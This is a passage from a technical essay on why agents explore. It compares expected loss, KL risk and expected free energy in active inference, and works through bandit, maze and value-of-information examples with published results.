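An agent can stop exploring even when it doesn't know the safe option's value exactly. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives a classic example in which the agent is unsure about both arms. It pulls each arm once and from then on chooses the one with the higher average. If the better arm fails on that first pull and the worse arm succeeds, the agent never tries the better arm again, because the better arm's average stays at zero while the worse arm's average, which includes one success, stays above zero. With arms that succeed 80% and 50% of the time, this happens to one agent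 in ten.

A further condition is that the agent's beliefs about an arm don't drift while it isn't pulling that arm. An agent that thinks the world may have changed should become less sure of old results. Suppose its estimate for the unknown arm moved a tenth of the remaining distance back to 0.5 on every turn without a pull. After one failure, the estimate would take 12 turns to rise from 0.33 to above 0.45, and the agent would then try the arm again. This is consistent with the martingale property, which concerns beliefs about a fixed quantity, because here the success rate may be changing.

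Finally, the agent must ignore how its beliefs will change. After one failure, it gives the unknown arm a one in three chance of success on the next pull. A success would raise that estimate to 0.5 and make the unknown arm the better choice, while another failure would lower it to 0.25. A risk-only agent with a fixed plan averages these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, gets one third again and stays with the safe arm. An agent that planned to keep the unknown arm only after a success would value the extra pull differently.

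These conditions also assume that the agent always takes the option with the lowest expected loss. Occasional random choices would break the loop, as they did for the randomly trained agents in the bacterial simulation.

### Why pessimism lasts and optimism doesn't

An agent corrects its overestimate of an option by choosing it and getting data, but it never gets the data that would correct an underestimate because it avoids that option.

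In the bandit example, the agent loses far less by trying a bad arm than by abandoning a good one. Suppose the unknown arm pays out only 20% of the time, so the agent's starting estimate of 0.5 is too optimistic. The agent then pulls the arm 1.7 times on average before leaving it for good. Each pull pays 0.25 less on average than the safe arm, so the agent loses about 0.4 of a payout in total. When it wrongly abandons an arm that pays out 80% of the time, it loses 0.35 of a payout on every later turn, or about 350 over a thousand turns.

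A success always raises the agent's estimate of the unknown arm, so the agent can abandon that arm only after a failure. The failure lowers the estimate, which stays at that lower value after the agent leaves.

The agent that always tumbled in the bacterial simulation had the same kind of false belief. It kept collecting data about tumbling, but those data could improve only its estimate for tumbling. A random turn should leave the agent facing the source about half the time. As long as its estimate for running was lower than that, even a perfectly accurate estimate for tumbling wouldn't have made it run.

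Banihashem and colleagues studied this difference between optimism and pessimism in a model of online reviews. Customers arrive one at a time, read all the earlier reviews of two products, choose one and add their own review. Each customer buys only once and has no reason to experiment for the benefit of later customers. A product with unlucky early reviews can therefore lose all its buyers, and it then gets no new reviews that could improve its rating.

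In this model, a pessimistic customer judges each product by the bottom of its confidence interval, the range of values that the reviews make plausible. The interval is wide when there are few reviews, so pessimism penalises the least-tried product most. Banihashem and colleagues add that such customers can be seen as moderately risk-averse. They proved that there is a guaranteed minimum chance that customers abandon the better product. When both products start with enough reviews, this minimum is the same for pessimistic customers as for unbiased ones, whatever their degree of pessimism.

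Optimistic customers judge each product by the top of its interval, which makes a product with few reviews attractive. Their purchases soon produce reviews that show whether the product is good or bad. Even a small share of sufficiently optimistic customers greatly reduces the losses of the whole group, because everyone else reads their reviews.

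## Does it matter which quantity is called risk?

An agent that minimises expected loss gives no weight to information. Many active inference papers, however, use "risk" to mean a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. An agent that minimises a divergence can have a reason to read the sign even if it looks only one move ahead. Whether an agent that "only minimises risk" explores therefore depends partly on what "risk" means.

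Friston and colleagues use "risk" in both senses. In one footnote they define Bayesian risk as expected loss, and in another they define risk as the KL divergence between the outcomes an agent predicts and those it prefers. In their appendix they describe Bayesian risk as this divergence and, in the next sentence, as expected surprisal, which is expected loss. The two quantities are equal only if the agent is certain what it will observe.

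### From expected loss to expected free energy

Let *Q(o)* be the probability that the agent predicts for outcome *o* after some action, and *P(o)* the probability of that outcome under its prior preferences. The KL risk over outcomes is

$$D_{KL}[Q(o)\,\|\,P(o)] = \sum_o Q(o)\ln\frac{Q(o)}{P(o)}$$

KL risk is zero when the agent's predicted distribution over outcomes matches its preferred distribution, and positive otherwise. An agent that minimises KL risk tries to get each outcome as often as its preferences specify, whereas an agent that minimises expected loss tries to get its most preferred outcome as often as possible.

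For the rat on the grid, losses of −1 for a safe outcome and 1 for a shock correspond to preferred probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the rat minimised expected loss, it would choose a square that never gave a shock. If it minimised KL risk instead, it would prefer a square that it knew gave a shock 12% of the time, because the KL risk there is zero, compared with 0.13 on the safe square.

Splitting the logarithm in the formula gives the link to expected loss:

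$$D_{KL}[Q(o)\,\|\,P(o)] = -\sum_o Q(o)\ln P(o) - H[Q(o)]$$

The first term on the right is expected loss, and *H[Q(o)]* is the entropy of the predicted outcomes. KL risk is therefore expected loss minus entropy, so minimising it favours actions with unpredictable outcomes.

An outcome can be unpredictable because the agent doesn't know the hidden state, or because the outcome would be random even if the agent did know it. Ambiguity is the second kind of unpredictability, averaged over the states the agent thinks possible. The rest of the entropy is information gain:

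$$H[Q(o)] = \text{information gain} + \text{ambiguity}$$

This is the same information gain as before, because observing the outcome reduces uncertainty about the state, on average, by as much as knowing the state would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. For the sign that is right 95% of the time, the two possible messages have an entropy of 0.69 nats. Of this, 0.49 is the sign's information gain, and the remaining 0.20 is ambiguity, because the sign sometimes points the wrong way.

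Active inference papers often write expected free energy as KL risk plus ambiguity. Substituting the two equations above gives

$$D_{KL}[Q(o)\,\|\,P(o)] + \text{ambiguity} = \text{expected loss} - \text{information gain}$$

KL risk by itself rewards all unpredictability, including pure noise. Adding ambiguity cancels the reward for noise and leaves the reward for information.

In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) prove this equality using separate symbols for what the agent predicts and what it prefers. They point out that the literature often writes *P(o)* for both. This makes the two easy to confuse, although the agent's predictions change as it learns and its preferences usually stay fixed.

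### Three places with equally preferred outcomes

Suppose an agent can visit one of three places. The first always shows a blank wall. The second has a sign that always points to the food, which the agent considers equally likely to be on the left or the right. The third shows the result of a fair coin flip unrelated to the food. The agent prefers all five possible outcomes equally, so each has a probability of 0.2 under its preferences and a loss of −ln 0.2 = 1.61.

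| Place | Expected loss | Information gain | Ambiguity | KL risk over outcomes | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 1.61 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Sign | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Coin flip | 1.61 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.61 |

The sign, the wall and the coin flip all have the same expected loss. KL risk is 0.69 lower for the sign than for the wall, but it is just as low for the coin flip. Of the three quantities, only expected free energy is lower for the sign than for both alternatives.

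The table also helps identify which risk Friston and colleagues used in their three-armed maze. Their risk-only rat was indifferent between the centre and the sign, which fits the definition in the footnote rather than the divergence in the appendix. If the rat had minimised KL risk over outcomes, it would have preferred the sign from the start, because the sign had two possible messages and the centre only one.

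On the grid, the rat would stay on its safe square under either definition. After one safe visit, the KL risk of staying is 0.08, compared with 0.43 for an unvisited square. Minimising KL risk over outcomes can make an agent read a sign when its options are otherwise equal, but it doesn't prevent lock-in when a known option is clearly better on average than an untried one.

A rat that minimises expected free energy would also stay on its safe square if the simulation used the exact information gain. Information gain can't exceed the entropy of the outcome, which is at most 0.69 nats when there are two possible outcomes. The expected loss is 0.97 higher on an unvisited square than on the safe one, so the information gained can't make up the difference, however far ahead the rat plans.

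The rat in the simulation explores because Friston and colleagues calculate novelty with an approximation. They take the reciprocal of an outcome's tally, subtract the reciprocal of the square's total tally and halve the result. With starting tallies of 1/64 for each outcome, an unvisited square has a novelty of ½ × (64 − 32) = 16 nats, more than twenty times the most information the rat can gain from a two-way outcome. Because the formula greatly overstates the information when the tallies are very small, the contrast between the two rats is not a clean comparison of expected loss with expected loss minus information gain.

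### Preferences over hidden states

An agent can also have preferences over hidden states instead of outcomes. The KL risk over states is

$$D_{KL}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)] = \sum_s Q(s)\ln\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}$$

where *Q(s)* is the agent's prediction of the state it will be in and *P(s)* its preference. The formula doesn't include any observation, so the agent gets no credit for going somewhere it can find out which state it is in.

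Each hidden state combines the agent's location, which is one of the three places in the table, with the side where the food is, so there are six states. Wherever the agent goes, it predicts two of the six with a probability of 0.5 each. If it prefers all six equally, the KL risk over states is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for every place. The agent is therefore indifferent between the wall, the sign and the coin flip, as it would be under expected loss.

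Adding ambiguity raises the coin flip to 1.79 but leaves the wall and the sign tied at 1.10, so this agent avoids noise without seeking information. Friston and colleagues' example of reducing ambiguity is switching on a light in the dark, and they call the result both unambiguous and informative. These properties are separate, because a pitch-dark room that looks black whatever is in it also has no ambiguity, yet the agent learns nothing by looking at it.

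The state version ranks the places differently because equal preferences over states imply unequal preferences over outcomes. An agent that wanted to spend a third of its time in each place would see the blank wall a third of the time and each message on the sign a sixth of the time. Each message's loss is therefore 0.69 higher than the wall's, which exactly offsets the sign's information gain. Giving an agent no preference between places can therefore produce a different result from giving it no preference between outcomes.

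Champion and colleagues show that KL risk over states plus ambiguity is never lower than KL risk over outcomes plus ambiguity, provided that the agent's preferences and predictions use the same probabilities of outcomes given states. The gap is the average divergence between what the agent would believe about the state after each outcome and what its preferences imply about the state given that outcome. This gap can vary between actions, so the action that minimises the first sum need not minimise the second, which is the expected free energy, although Champion and colleagues say that it does.

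They also show that some preferences over outcomes have no equivalent in terms of states. In their example, one outcome has probability 0.6 in the first state and 0.4 in the second. An agent that wanted this outcome 80% of the time would have to be in the first state with probability 2 and in the second with probability −1. The state version of expected free energy can only represent a preference for this outcome between 40% and 60% of the time.

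KL control, an engineering method, uses the KL risk over states with no ambiguity term. Friston and colleagues treat it as a special case of their theory in which ambiguity has a weight of zero. Engineers have applied KL control to systems whose state the agent can observe directly. States and outcomes are then the same, and the agent has no uncertainty about its present state to resolve. The method does encourage variety, because it spreads the agent across its preferred states instead of concentrating it on the best one.

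### Evidence and divergence objectives

In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) distinguish evidence objectives from divergence objectives. An agent with an evidence objective maximises the average log probability of its outcomes under its preferences, which is the same as minimising expected loss. An agent with a divergence objective minimises the KL divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes, which is the KL risk over outcomes. They argue that the desire to seek information comes from divergence objectives.

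They illustrate the difference by fitting a predicted distribution, under each objective, to a preference distribution with two peaks, one at 1 and a taller, narrower one at 4. Under the evidence objective, the prediction shrank to a very sharp spike at the highest peak. Under the divergence objective, it reproduced both peaks almost exactly. They suggest that the divergence objective could explain probability matching, in which people in some experiments choose options roughly in proportion to how often each is rewarded. The grid rat that would accept shocks 12% of the time behaves in much the same way.

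Millidge, Seth and Buckley go further and state that optimising an evidence objective "effectively mandates *minimizing* the information gain". If they were right, a risk-only agent would avoid information instead of merely ignoring it. They reach this conclusion by rewriting expected loss as

$$\text{expected loss} = D_{KL}[Q(o)\,\|\,P(o)] + H[Q(o)]$$

Minimising the whole expression does not penalise information, because the entropy on the right includes the information gain and the KL divergence includes it with the opposite sign. In the table, the entropy is 0.69 higher at the sign than at the wall, and the KL risk is 0.69 lower. The expected loss is the same at both, so the agent is indifferent to the information.

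An agent that minimises expected loss may still learn little as a side effect. It seeks its most preferred outcome, and it learns nothing from an outcome it can already predict, such as the spike in the illustration. If its most preferred outcomes happened to be informative, it would seek them just as readily.

Some other objectives do penalise information gain. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) asked whether exploration follows from the free energy principle, the idea that living things act to keep their observations unsurprising, which underlies active inference. Under this principle, an agent forms its beliefs by minimising variational free energy, a measure of how badly those beliefs account for what it has observed. They extended this measure to future observations and called the result the free energy of the future. It can be written as a term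 for undesirable outcomes plus information gain, so an agent that minimises it prefers actions that change its beliefs as little as possible.

If all five outcomes are equally preferred in every hidden state, this objective is 1.61 for the wall and the coin flip and 2.30 for the sign, so the agent would avoid the sign. Under these preferences, the ideal sign would be equally likely to point left or right wherever the food was, so a sign that reveals the food's location departs from the ideal.

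The penalty depends on how the preferences enter the model. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley also show that the free energy of the future minus information gain equals expected free energy. Since expected free energy is expected loss minus information gain, the free energy of the future must equal expected loss, and the agent is again indifferent to information. This version assumes that the agent has preferences only about outcomes and correctly infers the hidden state from them. Gaining information is penalised only when the preferences also specify how outcomes should relate to states.

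They propose replacing expected free energy with the divergence between the agent's predicted and desired futures, over states and outcomes together. When the preferences concern outcomes alone and the agent updates correctly, this divergence equals the KL risk over outcomes. They describe the part of this divergence that favours unpredictable outcomes as a further exploratory term. That description is weak, because an agent can visit the coin flip in the table for ever without learning anything about the food.

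Millidge, Seth and Buckley place control as inference, a widely used approach in reinforcement learning, on the evidence side. It treats choosing an action as working out which actions would be most probable if the goal had been achieved. In its standard form, the agent maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its actions. Because this bonus is for the entropy of actions rather than outcomes, it makes the agent vary its moves at random, as an ε-greedy agent does, but gives it no reason to choose the sign over any other place with the same expected reward.

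### How strongly the agent prefers its goals

Millidge, Seth and Buckley note that evidence and divergence objectives become identical when the preferences are highly peaked. This is because stronger preferences multiply the differences in loss between outcomes but don't change the entropy of a given prediction. With two possible outcomes, entropy never contributes more than 0.69 nats.

Suppose the agent in the table slightly prefers the blank wall, so each message on the sign has a loss 0.3 nats higher. The wall is about 1.35 times as likely as each message under the agent's preferences. An agent that minimises expected loss goes to the wall, while one that minimises KL risk or expected free energy goes to the sign, which scores better by 0.39 nats. If the preference becomes ten times as strong, the gap in loss rises to 3 nats. The sign then scores worse by 2.31 nats, and all three agents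 go to the wall.

Stronger preferences don't remove the difference when two options have exactly the same expected loss. Sajid and colleagues' mouse preferred cheese to the wrong arm by 12 nats, but it had no preference between being at the centre and being at the sign, so the information term could still send it to the sign.

In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) tested hard and soft preferences in simulation. Their agents had to cross a 3 by 3 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. The agents could see where they were but had to learn where each move would take them. Agents with hard preferences put nearly all the probability on the goal square, while those with soft preferences spread it over several squares according to their distance from the goal. Half of the agents also received goal shaping, a separate intermediate target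 for each step.

The researchers trained ten agents of each type for 200 episodes of five steps. With goal shaping, all agents with hard preferences reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Those with soft preferences took longer, and some still failed in several episodes after the main learning phase. Without shaping, both groups did worse. Their success rates fell sharply around episode 50 before recovering, and in most later episodes at least 60% of the agents reached the goal. Here, the agents with soft preferences did better by less than one percentage point on the researchers' overall measure.

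The agents with intermediate targets succeeded most often but learned less about the grid. The agents without them made more mistakes and eventually discovered all six shortest routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that knowing all six could help if an obstacle later blocked some of them, although they did not test this.

The experiment shows that an agent with an information term can still explore little if its preferences specify exactly where it should be at each step. It doesn't compare objectives, because all four types of agent minimised expected free energy, including a term for learning how moves work. The low exploration came mainly from the intermediate targets. Hardness alone made little difference in a world this small, and with only ten agents per group, a gap of less than one percentage point may be chance.

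### The dark-room problem

Critics of active inference have raised a similar worry about agents that minimise surprise. If creatures avoid surprise, they should find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark discuss the objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

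The usual reply is that surprise depends on what a creature's model leads it to expect. A dark room is predictable, but a human who stayed in one would become hungry and thirsty, and those outcomes are very improbable under the human's model. As *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* puts it, a human doesn't expect to spend long periods in a dark room, "although a bat might".

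The reply rebuts the objection that the theory predicts every agent will prefer a dark room. In the terms used here, it gives the room a high expected loss, so an agent that minimises expected loss will leave and look for somewhere with a lower one. But once the agent finds a place with food, water and light, it can stay there for good, like the rat on its safe square.

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* separates the question of why creatures avoid impoverished environments from the question of why they explore new ones. *The Problems with Prediction* similarly distinguishes specifying where an organism will settle from explaining how it explores from there. Changing an agent's preferences can explain why it avoids impoverished environments, because the change moves the place where it settles. It explains exploration only if the agent's preferences, objective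 or plans give it a reason to keep learning after it arrives.

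## Would an agent that plans over its future beliefs explore?

Planning can give an agent that cares only about expected loss a reason to learn, but only if the plan is closed-loop, meaning that later moves depend on what the agent has observed by then. This is the main objection to the claim that risk-only agents don't explore, and it is correct in the three-armed maze.

Sajid and colleagues' mouse chose among ten fixed pairs of moves, each with an expected utility of 0. Suppose it could also choose the plan "visit the sign, then enter the arm it points to", which has an expected utility of 5.76. A mouse that maximised expected utility would then visit the sign on every trial, even though its calculation has no term for information.

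Descriptions of the maze often leave this plan out. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) says that a purely goal-directed agent would go straight to one of the arms instead of visiting the sign. Friston and colleagues write that the expected payoff of their version is "the same for every sequence of moves". That is true of fixed sequences, but reading their sign and following it has an expected loss of −1.8, compared with 0 for staying in the centre. *Active Inference* (2026) uses a similar maze to distinguish different kinds of agent, and it limits the agent to planning one move at a time so that it "cannot simply look two steps ahead". Without this limit, a visit to the sign wouldn't show whether the agent valued information for its own sake.

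### Free information never makes the best choice worse

The maze illustrates a general theorem. If an agent can make an observation before it acts, and observing adds nothing to its loss, then its lowest expected loss is never higher than without the observation. Frank Ramsey proved a version in a note published after his death, Leonard Savage included the result in his 1954 book, and the statistician I. J. Good gave a well-known proof in 1967.

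The proof is short. Let *a\** be the best action under the agent's current belief, and let *a*ₒ be the best action after observation *o*. Since *a*ₒ is the best action under the updated belief, it does at least as well there as *a\**:

$$\sum_s p(s\mid o)\,L(a_o,s) \le \sum_s p(s\mid o)\,L(a^*,s)$$

Now average both sides over the possible observations. The average of the updated beliefs is the current belief, so the right side becomes the expected loss of *a\** today:

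$$\sum_o p(o)\,\min_a \sum_s p(s\mid o)\,L(a,s) \le \min_a \sum_s p(s)\,L(a,s)$$

Wei gives the same proof in terms of rewards. The two sides differ by the value of information. On the left, the agent chooses an action for each observation and then averages, whereas on the right it averages first and has to choose a single action.

Plotting value against belief for the rat's maze shows the same thing. Let *p* be the rat's belief that the food is on the left, and let value be negative expected loss. The left arm has a value of 4*p* − 2, the right arm 2 − 4*p* and the centre 0. Each of these is a straight line, and the best attainable value follows whichever is highest. It forms a V that falls from 2 at *p* = 0 to 0 at *p* = 0.5 and rises to 2 again at *p* = 1. This curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. An observation moves the belief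 to one of several points whose average is the current belief. Because the curve is convex, the average of the best values at those points is at least the best value at the current belief.

Good and bad news cancelled for the rat with a fixed plan because it chose the same arm whatever the sign showed, which made its expected loss a linear function of its belief. A rat that can change arms after reading the sign does better. Suppose it believes with probability 0.8 that the food is on the left. If the sign points left, it chooses the left arm, with an expected loss of −1.95. If the sign points right, it switches to the right arm, where the expected loss is −1.30, compared with 1.30 for the left arm. Weighted by the probability of each sign, the average is −1.8. The best the rat can do without the sign is −1.2, so reading the sign lowers its expected loss by 0.6.

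Ronald Howard, who developed a theory of information value in 1966, defined the value of perfect information as what a decision-maker would give up to have the uncertainty resolved, for example by a clairvoyant. At even odds, a clairvoyant would be worth 2 to the rat and the 95% sign is worth 1.8. In one simulation by Friston and colleagues, visiting the sign added a loss of 1. The rat that planned two moves still went there at first, but it switched to going straight to the food at trial 12 instead of trial 16. Its objective included an information term, but it didn't need one to justify the early visits, because reading the sign and following it still has an expected loss of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, which is better than staying in the centre.

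In the early 1950s David Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker, whatever their losses, exactly when the second is equivalent to a garbled copy of the first. For instance, a sign that is right 80% of the time is equivalent to a sign that is right 95% of the time but that someone then reverses at random one time in six. So a rat that plans correctly could not do better with the 80% sign than with the 95% sign.

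### When information is worth nothing

Information has no value if one action remains the best whatever the agent observes. Suppose the rat is 97% sure that the food is on the left. If the sign points right, the rat is still 63% sure that the food is on the left, so it enters the left arm anyway. The sign has an information gain of 0.07 nats but a value of zero. The sign that reveals only the colour of the food has a value of zero for the same reason.

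The theorem also assumes that the observation is free, but visiting a sign takes time. Suppose the mouse earned its utility on every move it spent in an arm. It would earn that utility twice if it went straight to an arm, but only once if it read the sign first. At even odds, reading the sign would still be better, with an expected utility of 5.76 compared with 0. Once the mouse was more than 75% sure where the cheese was, it would do better to go straight there.

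An agent that minimises expected loss over closed-loop plans seeks information only if it could change the agent's later actions and is expected to reduce loss by more than the loss incurred in getting it.

### Planning over beliefs

To plan in this way over many moves, an agent can treat its own belief as the state of the problem. A belief-state decision process describes how each action and observation would lead from one belief to the next. The best attainable value of a belief *b* is

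$$V(b) = \max_a\Big[r(b,a) + \sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V(b_{a,o})\Big]$$

where *r(b,a)* is the expected reward of action *a* on this move, which is its expected loss with the sign reversed, and *b*ₐ,ₒ is the belief after taking *a* and observing *o*. An open-loop planner replaces the sum with the value of a single belief, the average of all the *b*ₐ,ₒ. Because the best attainable value is convex, this replacement can only lower it.

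The agent can solve the equation by backward induction, working out the last move first. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) trace the method to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work on chess in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. For the rat's last move, a belief of 0.5 has a value of 0, and a belief of 0.95 or 0.05 has a value of 1.8. On the first move, staying in the centre leaves the belief at 0.5, while visiting the sign changes it to 0.95 or 0.05. The visit therefore has a value of 1.8, all of it from the better choice it allows on the next move.

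The same method works when the agent doesn't know the parameters of its model, such as how often an arm pays out. The state then includes the tallies the agent uses to estimate them. Michael Duff called these problems Bayes-adaptive decision processes in his 2002 doctoral thesis.

In the earlier bandit example, the risk-only agent abandoned an unknown arm after a single failure. It estimated that the arm paid out one third of the time, while a safe arm paid out 45% of the time. Suppose the agent plans ahead and has two pulls left. If it tries the unknown arm again, it expects 1/3 of a payout from that pull. A success would raise its estimate to 0.5, so it would use the same arm for the last pull. After a failure, it would use the safe arm. The plan is worth 1/3 + 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.45 = 0.80, compared with 0.90 for two pulls of the safe arm. Trying the unknown arm again isn't worthwhile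 with two pulls left, but it would be with enough pulls left.

| Pulls left | Gain from trying the unknown arm again, in payouts |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.117 |
| 2 | −0.100 |
| 4 | −0.050 |
| 6 | 0.005 |

With six pulls left, the agent tries the arm again, because a success would be useful for long enough to outweigh the likely failure. It still minimises only expected loss. Even a far-sighted agent can eventually give up on a good arm, depending on its prior beliefs and how much it discounts the future.

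Looking ahead doesn't help if the agent is wrong about what it will know. Engineers sometimes simplify planning with a method called QMDP, in which the agent assumes that it will know the hidden state for certain after its next move. As Wei points out, such an agent doesn't take actions to gather information. In the maze, it would expect to know where the food was by its second move, whether it had visited the sign or stayed in the centre. It would therefore be indifferent between the two. The risk-only rat is also indifferent, but because it is an open-loop planner and expects to learn nothing.

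### The rat on the safe square makes no mistake

The rat that sat still on the grid would have stayed there even if it had planned over its future beliefs. A new square could at best be as safe as the one it already occupied, and if the new square gave a shock, the rat would go back. The visit would therefore risk a shock for no gain. If its own square ever gave a shock, the rat could look for another one then.

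Friston and colleagues give much the same explanation when they write that the rat "has no imperative to move", because it has no preferences about its location. Its behaviour is a failure only by an outside standard, such as that of an experimenter who wants the rat to learn the layout.

A small change to the losses would make exploring worthwhile. Suppose the rat believed that a neighbouring square had a 10% chance of holding food, with a loss of −3 on every visit, and would otherwise give a shock every time. The expected loss of that square is 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.6, so a rat with a fixed plan would never go there. A rat with a closed-loop plan could look once, stay if it found food and return if it got a shock. With *n* moves left, the expected loss of this plan is

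$$0.1\,(-3n) + 0.9\,\big[1-(n-1)\big] = 1.8 - 1.2n$$

while the expected loss of staying put is −*n*. Looking is better whenever the rat has more than nine moves left. With 20 moves left, it has an expected loss of −22.2, compared with −20 for staying.

In Friston and colleagues' version where the rat prefers the centre, squares also differ in value. A risk-only rat with a closed-loop plan would then have a reason to learn which squares were safe, if it planned far enough ahead to benefit from reaching the centre.

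### How much can an observation be worth?

Wei proves that the closed-loop value of any action under any belief is at least as high as its open-loop value. The proof applies the theorem about free information to the last move and then works backwards.

He also shows how information gain limits the value of an observation. For a single decision,

$$\text{value of information} \le R_{max}\sqrt{2 \times \text{information gain}}$$

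where *R*ₘₐₓ is the size of the largest reward or penalty. For the rat at even odds, *R*ₘₐₓ is 2 and the sign's information gain is 0.49 nats, which gives a limit of 1.99. The actual value of 1.8 is close to it. For the sign that reveals the colour of the food, the limit is 2.35 and the actual value is 0. An observation that teaches the agent nothing is therefore worth nothing, but one that teaches it a lot may be worth nothing too.

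For problems with many moves, Wei multiplies the limit by 1/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, is the weight each move gets relative to the one before it. The resulting limit covers only the benefit of taking the next observation into account while the rest of the plan stays open-loop. A closed-loop planner also benefits from later observations, so the whole gap between the two planners can exceed this limit.

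Wei's main theorem concerns the usual form of active inference, which combines open-loop beliefs with an information term. He argues that the information term makes up for some of what the agent loses by not planning over its future beliefs. The theorem compares how far two agents fall short of the best closed-loop planner:

$$\text{shortfall without the term} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,I$$

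$$\text{shortfall with the term} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,I - \frac{C+1}{1-\gamma}\,I$$

Here *I* is the best planner's average information gain per move, and *C* limits how much more often the agent reaches any situation than the best planner does. The quantity ε measures how poor the best planner's actions look to the open-loop agent. The last term in the second line is the improvement due to the information term. If γ is 0.9 and *R*ₘₐₓ is 2, it reduces the information-dependent part of the bound by about 6%.

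These are upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound on one agent's shortfall doesn't prove that its actual shortfall is smaller. The theorem also makes strong assumptions, including that every action the agents take has an information gain of at least 2 nats. To gain that much, an agent would have to pick out the truth from at least eight equally likely possibilities on every move. The sign in the maze offers at most 0.69 nats, so the theorem doesn't apply to the maze.

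Wei also assumes that the agent with the information term does no worse on ε than the agent without it. He considers this reasonable because a reward for information should make the agent behave more like the best planner, but this reason is close to what the theorem is supposed to establish. He also assumes that the agent's preferences are strong enough to stop it from neglecting its task to collect information. He describes the requirements on the agents' behaviour as conservative and notes that in many problems the hidden state soon becomes clear, after which all three agents act almost alike.

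The interpretation is useful even though the theorem gives it only limited support. In the maze, an information term leads a one-move planner to the sign that a two-move planner would visit without that term. The two planners can choose differently in other problems, because the information term also rewards learning facts that the agent can't use.

### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues asked when an agent that minimises expected free energy also collects the most reward. They considered the limit in which the agent's preferences are so strong that it wants only the outcomes with the highest reward. In this limit, information matters only when the agent chooses between equally rewarding options.

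In this limit, Da Costa and colleagues proved that standard active inference, which evaluates fixed sequences of moves, is optimal when the agent plans one move ahead, but not always when it plans further. Sophisticated inference, which Friston and colleagues' rat uses to work out how its beliefs would change, is optimal for any finite number of moves because it coincides with backward induction. Both results assume that the agent already knows how its actions affect the world and that it infers the hidden state exactly.

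The result for sophisticated inference supports the objection. In the limit where the information term can only break ties, the agent would still read the sign because it had planned what to do with the message. Friston and colleagues make the same connection when they note that their method becomes Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning in that limit.

The standard method falls short partly because of how it picks a move. It gives each fixed sequence of moves a probability, with lower expected free energy giving a higher probability. It then adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that start with the same move and picks the move with the highest total. Sequences that the agent would never complete can therefore raise a move's total.

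This may explain why Sajid and colleagues' utility-maximising mouse never started a trial by entering an arm. Four of its ten fixed pairs begin in the centre, four begin at the sign and one begins in each arm. All ten have the same expected utility, so if the mouse chose by adding up probabilities, the centre and the sign would get 40% each and each arm would get 10%. The mouse would then switch at random between the centre and the sign, as it did in the simulation, with no need for a larger penalty. The explanation doesn't work for the rat that looked only one move ahead, because it had just one option for each place.

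### Two replies from active inference

Supporters of active inference can accept the theorem about free information and still argue for an information term, partly because exact planning over beliefs is rarely possible. On the grid, the rat has five possible moves, each of which can end in a safe outcome or a shock, so each further move multiplies the number of branches by ten. Planning four moves ahead produces 10,000 branches, and planning all 64 produces 10⁶⁴. With an information term, the rat can give learning some weight by comparing only the five moves available now.

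Friston and colleagues nevertheless use closed-loop planning, and keep it manageable by ignoring branches with a probability below 1/16. An agent that uses this shortcut would overlook a 5% chance of finding food, however valuable the food was. Da Costa and colleagues list other shortcuts, such as searching the tree selectively or training a neural network to plan, and note that reinforcement learning faces the same rapid growth in branches. Some trained networks learn to explore without any explicit bonus for information. Exact planning is difficult enough to justify approximating it, and an information term is one of several ways to do so. But this difficulty doesn't show that an agent that cares only about expected loss has no reason to explore.

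The other reply is that an agent may need knowledge for more than its present task. Friston and colleagues write that expected free energy makes an agent seek information "beyond what is necessary for solving a particular task". A rat that had mapped the grid would be better prepared if its preferences later changed.

A closed-loop planner can also prepare for a new task if its model includes the possibility. Suppose the rat on the safe square believed it had a 10% chance of having to cross the maze later, and that a map would then save it 50 units of loss. Having the map would reduce its expected loss by 5 units, which it could weigh against the shocks it expected from exploring. The reply is stronger when the new task is missing from the agent's model. Expected loss then gives the agent no reason to prepare, while an information term still gives it a reason to learn, though not necessarily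 what the task will require.

### Does active inference include expected utility theory?

Da Costa and colleagues present expected utility as a special case of active inference, obtained by removing the ambiguity and information terms from expected free energy. In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025) disputes the broader claim that active inference therefore subsumes expected utility theory as economists understand it.

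Kuhn begins with Sajid and colleagues' statement that an agent which maximises expected utility is indifferent between the sign and the centre. He treats each complete strategy as a lottery, which is a probability distribution over payoffs. With a reward of 1 and a punishment of −1, entering an arm blindly has an average payoff of 0, whereas visiting the sign and following it yields 1 for certain. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore prefers to visit the sign and follow it.

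Kuhn is right about the theory, because Savage's axioms allow an act to be a complete plan with different moves for different observations. Sajid and colleagues' statement is accurate only for an agent that, like their mouse, is restricted to fixed sequences of moves.

His next example is a maze from Da Costa and colleagues, in which a player wins or loses $1,000 on each turn spent in an arm. Their reward-maximising player sometimes stayed in the centre, but a player who planned both moves would never do that. Visiting the sign first brings $1,000 for certain, while trying an arm first brings either $2,000 or nothing, because the player can switch after a loss. Both plans average $1,000, so a player who cares only about average winnings has no preference between them.

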